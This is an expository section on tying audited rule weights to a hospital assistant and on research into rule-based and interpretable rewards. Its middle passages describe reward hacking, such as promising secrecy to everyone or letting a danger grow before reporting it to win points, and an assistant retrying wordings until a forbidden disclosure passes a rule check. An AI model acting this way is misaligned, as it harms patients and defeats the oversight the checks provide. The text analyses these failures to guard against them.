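Once the committee has adopted a set of weights, the hospital still has to connect them to an assistant that talks to patients. The rule model can make the decisions, or it can check what a language model proposes to do. It can also supply the reward or the labels for training a neural model that will later decide without it. An audit of the weights covers the assistant's behaviour most fully when the rule model makes the decisions, and least fully when it is used only for training.

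### Deciding, checking and rewarding

If the rule model makes the decision, the extractor processes the conversation, the formula determines whether to tell the doctor, and a program carries out the result. The audit then covers the whole path to the decision, but not the note to the doctor. A language model would probably write that note, which might mention the patient's drinking as well as her missed pills.

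When the rule model serves as a check, a language model proposes an action and the rules allow or block it. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, list several recent systems of this kind, including one that writes an agent's intended actions as logical constraints and checks them before they run. The audit covers which proposals get through, but not actions the language model fails to propose. If an assistant never suggests calling the doctor, the check has nothing to block, so the hospital would have to run the rules on every conversation and treat silence as a proposal. Retries also weaken the check. If the extractor wrongly clears 5 per cent of forbidden disclosures, and its errors on different wordings are independent, an assistant that tries ten wordings will get at least one through about 40 per cent of the time.

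If the rule model supplies a reward, the audit covers only the training signal. Training adjusts the neural model's parameters to earn more reward, and by the time the model meets patients, the rules are gone. This kind of training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible result of training is

log-odds of telling after training = log-odds before training + (score for telling − score for silence) / β.

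For the patient with the heart medicine, weights of 2 on Harm and 1 on Promise give telling the doctor a one-point lead. A model that told the doctor 50 per cent of the time before training does so 73 per cent of the time afterwards if β is 1, and 99.995 per cent of the time if β is 0.1. A model that started at 1 per cent ends at 3 per cent if β is 1. The same audited weights therefore produce three different assistants. Real training usually stops short of the best possible result, which adds more variation.

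A reward can also encourage a model to change the facts that the rules weigh. Suppose engineers score whole conversations by adding up the weights in favour of whatever the assistant did. If silence earns 1 point only after a promise, the assistant can gain points by promising secrecy to everybody. If reporting a danger earns 2 points and preventing one earns nothing, it scores higher by letting a danger develop and then reporting it. The weights may still be good for comparing two actions in a given case, which is all the audit examined. Engineers can avoid this problem by fixing the conversation up to the moment of decision and comparing only the actions available then.

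Some weights may also be hard to train on. *SAVeR²* (2026), which adds several safety scores into one reward, reports unstable training and worse final results when one score had four times the weight of the others. If engineers make a committee's weights more equal to keep training stable, they train on weights that nobody has audited.

### Rewards with learned weights

OpenAI added rules to the reward for a chatbot's refusals, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. A language model computes about 20 numbers for each response, such as the probability that it contains judgmental language. If these numbers are φ₁, φ₂ and so on,

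total reward = neural reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The system learns the weights from pairs of synthetic responses, which a written policy ranks. For each pair, training minimises

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one),

which reaches zero when the better response leads by a full point. Suppose two refusals differ only in that one is judgmental. If the neural reward model already puts the polite one a point ahead, the weight on judgmental language can be zero. If it prefers the judgmental one by three points, the rules have to make up four. The learned weights therefore measure how much correction the neural model needs, and an auditor who read them as the importance of each rule would be wrong.

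Human evaluators judged that the chatbot trained with this method avoided unsafe content in 97 per cent of its responses and answered 97 per cent of acceptable requests. A chatbot trained on human safety judgements scored 100 and 85 per cent on the same measures. The result depended on a capable grader, since accuracy in grading the individual statements ranged from 44 per cent for the smallest language model to 94 per cent for the largest.

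A concept bottleneck reward model has no separate neural score to correct. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) score each answer on ten named qualities, including honesty, safety and readability, and then combine the scores. For a prompt x and an answer y,

reward(x, y) = w₁(x)·c₁(x, y) + w₂(x)·c₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)·c₁₀(x, y).

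The weights are learned, but a neural network produces a new set for each prompt x. An auditor can read the ten weights for one conversation but has no single list that applies to every conversation. The network might give safety a weight of 2 when a patient talks about medicine and 0.5 when she talks about her daughter. The auditor would have to sample many conversations and look for a pattern to tell whether this difference is a sensible response to context or a mistake.

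GPT-4o labeled which of two answers was better on each quality. Because labels are expensive, Laguna and colleagues had their system request the labels predicted to be most informative. Its accuracy on the qualities improved faster than it did with randomly chosen labels, but its accuracy on overall preferences was about the same. The experiments tested only the reward model, not an assistant trained on it.

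*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses a single list of weights for all prompts. The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 behaviours that a language model can score, and kept 89 that mattered in their experiments. They then had each of three open models rank candidate answers using the constitution as a guide, and fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the rankings. For Google's Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see the weight's sign in the list and change it.

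### Rewards and labels with fixed weights

In other systems, the rules are learned or written by hand, but their weights are fixed. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, pairs of answers and asks it to explain why one is better. The model then extracts rules from its chain of reasoning and merges the duplicates, which leaves 1 to 2 per cent of the original number. During training, a smaller language model marks each rule as satisfied or not. The share of satisfied rules is multiplied by 10, reduced by 7.5 and added to a neural reward model's score in the total reward. Every rule has the same weight, so if there were 20 rules, each would be worth half a point.

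Rules with equal weights can still emphasise one quality more than others if they overlap. One of the extracted rules requires conciseness and another requires a balance of thoroughness and brevity, so brevity counts at least twice. The verifier is also instructed to count a rule as satisfied only if the response is also concise, a condition that an auditor who had only the list of rules would miss. This condition seems to matter a great deal, and may be the most influential instruction in the system. After an adjustment for length, the full system won 21.6 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the best baseline won 16.8 per cent. Two versions listed as lacking the condition, one of which also left out the scaling, won 16.5 and 14.5 per cent.

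The verifier's answers were also inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong had it judge the same rule on the same response 100 times, about 83 per cent of its answers matched the majority on average. For training they used a setting that always returns the most likely answer, which removes the variation but not the underlying uncertainty. The rules still clearly helped during a second pass through the data. Models trained on the neural reward alone began to lose quality, a common sign that they are exploiting the reward model's mistakes, while the model trained with rules did not. One baseline with settings tuned to control length also maintained its quality on the familiar test, but it did worse on the unfamiliar one.

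Lyu and Rahmani learn no weights either. A language model records ten attributes of each request and response, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules convert these attributes into one of five verdicts, which have a fixed order from best to worst:

1. helpful answer
2. justified refusal
3. partial answer
4. unjustified refusal
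5. harmful answer

A training pair consists of two responses to the same request, and the one with the better verdict is labeled as preferred. A logic solver confirmed that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same case. The system stores the attributes, rules and verdicts, so anyone can recompute a label without running the language model again.

A correct derivation can still produce the wrong label if it starts from a wrong attribute. Suppose a student writing an essay asks why a certain poison is dangerous. If the language model correctly records that the student did not ask for a method or steps, an answer counts as helpful and a refusal as unjustified, so the label favours the answer. If it wrongly records a request for steps, the answer counts as harmful and the refusal as justified, and the label reverses. When Lyu and Rahmani compared the attributes with the majority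 view of six human raters, the language model had recorded a request for steps in 43 of the 182 prompts where the raters saw none, though it never missed a real one. When two other language models recorded the attributes instead, 46 and 40 of the 465 training labels reversed.

The experiment also shows that a sound rule base guarantees little about the trained model. Lyu and Rahmani used the 465 pairs to train a Gemma model by direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of the preferred response without a separate reward model. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused fell from 45.2 to 40.8 per cent, as intended. But the share of toxic requests that it refused also fell, from 86.1 to 85.0 per cent, which nobody could have predicted by reading the eight rules, since they rank a harmful answer below every kind of refusal. The likely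 cause is that most pairs favoured a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal, and few taught the model when to refuse. The drop is small, and some of the extra answers may have been safe, because the detector only looked for refusal phrases near the start of a response.

| Work | How much each rule or quality counts | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Learned | The neural reward model and the grader |
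| Laguna and colleagues | Learned, and different for each prompt | The networks that produce scores and weights |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Learned, then edited by hand | The language model that scores behaviours |
| Wang and Xiong | Fixed, and equal for all rules | The neural reward model and the verifier |
| Lyu and Rahmani | No weights; a fixed order of verdicts | The language model that records attributes |

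### Training corrections back into a network

A designer can also start with a trained network and use logic to find out what it has learned. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) use Logic Tensor Networks to do this for a network that classifies images. For each concept, such as "striped" or "horse-like", they collect 150 example images and as many counterexamples, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the concept from the network's internal state. The probes serve as predicates in logical formulas, so a user can measure how far the network satisfies a given formula. For example, "Horse-like and striped → zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 across 3,000 images.

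That rule misclassifies the quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, so the researchers added a correction, "horse-like and striped and not black-and-white → not zebra". The network satisfied the correction only to degree 0.09 at first, but to degree 0.94 after five rounds of further training on it. For the quagga image, "zebra" had dropped to 0.08, while "horse-like and striped" still scored 0.97. The second score matters because an if-then formula is also true when its condition is false, so the network could have satisfied the correction merely by no longer recognising stripes.

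The correction has no learned weight, and its truth value measures how closely the network follows the rule, not how important the rule is. A hospital could use the same cycle to check whether an assistant treats "Promise and not Consent" as a reason for silence, and train in a correction if it doesn't. The auditor would have to retest the probes after each round, because training changes the internal state they read. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also cite experiments in which fairness constraints reduced unequal treatment in predictions of income, credit risk and reoffending without loss of accuracy. They leave language models to future work.

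### Inspecting the values inside a neural model

The rival approach is to leave the preferences in the neural model and study its internal state directly. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 open models using a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for care, they averaged a model's internal state over scenarios about care and subtracted the average over other scenarios. They then added multiples of that direction to the internal state while the model answered a moral questionnaire:

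new state = old state + α × direction.

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers changed almost linearly with α. The test slightly favors this result because the researchers used the layer of each model where steering worked best. But it shows that the directions affect the answers rather than merely correlating with them. The directions also exist before any fine-tuning. In the models trained only to predict text, all five concerns were already detectable in Reddit posts, though in the weakest case the two groups of posts differed by only 0.16 standard deviations.

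Steering still wouldn't give an auditor of the home-care assistant the number that the committee wants, which is how much weight the model gives care relative to loyalty without steering. It only shows how far the answers move when somebody steers the model towards care. Further training also changes the readings. Fine-tuning made Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model about 20 times as responsive to steering and made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive, so the auditor would have to repeat the measurements after every update.

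The method suits some models better than others. *reward-lens* reports that adding a direction for agreement to one reward model, Skywork, raised its score almost perfectly linearly, by about one point per unit. A second reward model, ArmoRM, responded about 1% as strongly to the directions tested. If an auditor finds no effect in a model like ArmoRM, the model may not use the concept or may represent it in another form.

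Labels on individual neurons are weaker evidence than steering. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded the most active neurons in one model on 54 moral prompts. Only about 5 per cent had automatically written descriptions related to ethics. In trolley problems, where the model must choose between one life and five, the most active neuron with such a description typically ranked third by activity, compared with ninth for other prompts. Dasdan and colleagues warn against reading much into either number. Neurons with no moral label may carry out moral reasoning, and a highly active neuron may not affect the verdict, so only an intervention can settle which neurons matter.

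### Coverage against explicit commitments

The best argument for leaving values in the neural model is that it can respond to considerations nobody listed. A nurse who hears that a patient is afraid of her doctor knows at once that this matters. A large model trained on human text and judgements may well recognise it too, whereas the rules need a new predicate. Designers of rule-based rewards seem to recognise this advantage. Mu and colleagues kept the neural reward model alongside their rules, and when they removed its score for safety-related prompts, the chatbot refused acceptable requests slightly more often. Gaebler and colleagues included 89 behaviours in their reward, but still warn that training pressure can shift to whatever the list leaves out. On one set of prompts, for two of the three models tested, their reward agreed with leading neural reward models about as often as those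 models agreed with each other. On the other sets, it agreed less often.

The best argument for rules is that people can commit to them before a case arises and change them later without collecting new judgements. Rules also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Someone who rejects one of Lyu and Rahmani's labels can point to a wrong attribute, a bad rule or the order of the verdicts, though nobody has yet tested whether human auditors find more errors this way.

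A limited vocabulary can even be an advantage. Gaebler and colleagues corrupted preference labels to favour stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Assistants trained with neural reward models learned the bias, which also spread to their film recommendations. The rule-based reward barely changed. It included a score for treating men and women differently but couldn't directly express which jobs each should get, so it had little capacity to learn the stereotype.

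The argument for explicit rules seems stronger for confidentiality, to the extent that the hospital has a written policy and only a few kinds of decision fall under it. It is much weaker for the assistant's other work, such as judging how gently to raise a subject with a frightened patient, because nobody has a list of rules for that.

### Evidence that a trained model follows the rules

In the most convincing experiments so far, researchers edit a weight, retrain the model and measure what changes. Gaebler and colleagues kept the prompts and candidate answers fixed, changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those answers. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, all three models moved to the right, including on political topics left out of training. Penalising sycophancy made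 the models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. This effect carried over to arguments, although the models were trained on poems and mathematical solutions.

The weights' effects were not fully independent. Changing the political weights left harmfulness roughly the same, but raising the weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, Gemma most of all. The experiments also changed only a few of the 89 weights, and none tested an exception, such as a release that cancels a promise. The models learned from existing answers, so they had little opportunity to discover new ones that the grader would overrate. Gaebler and colleagues leave open what happens when a model generates its own answers during training and learns from the rewards they receive.

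The hospital could run the same kind of experiment by training three copies of the assistant with weights of 0, 1 and 3 on Promise. If the training works as intended, the copies should differ when the assistant has made a promise and behave alike when it hasn't. Changes in log-odds are more informative than exact percentages, which are hard to predict because they depend on β and on the starting model. Under the formula for ideal training, the change in each case should be proportional to the difference in score. With weights of 2 and 1, that difference is 2 for danger alone, 1 for danger with a promise and −1 for a promise alone. If the log-odds of telling changed by 4, 2 and −2, the assistant would have learned both rules in the right proportion. If they changed by 4, 4 and 0, it would have learned to report danger but nothing about promises, even if its average reward was high.

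The graders in such a test should not rely on the extractor that produced the rewards. If the extractor labels distress as danger, an assistant that has learned to report distress will get a perfect score from it. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their automated evaluation, which reused the graders from training, and they added human evaluators who didn't know which chatbot had written each response. The hospital could ask clinicians to grade responses without knowing which assistant wrote them, using the contrast cases it wrote for the rule model and some kinds of case it had kept out of training entirely.

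Internal methods can add to this evidence. An auditor could find the direction in the trained assistant's activations that represents a promise, remove it, and see whether decisions about promised secrets change. If they change as the weight predicts across several different wordings, the assistant is probably using the promise rather than a phrase that often accompanies one. If they don't change, the auditor may have found the wrong direction.

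Even an assistant that passes all these tests will encounter conversations they didn't cover. The hospital can therefore keep the rule model running as a check after training and send a nurse every case where its output differs from the assistant's. Some of these differences will arise because the assistant departed from the policy, and others because it accounted for something the rules leave out, which gives the committee a new exception to consider.
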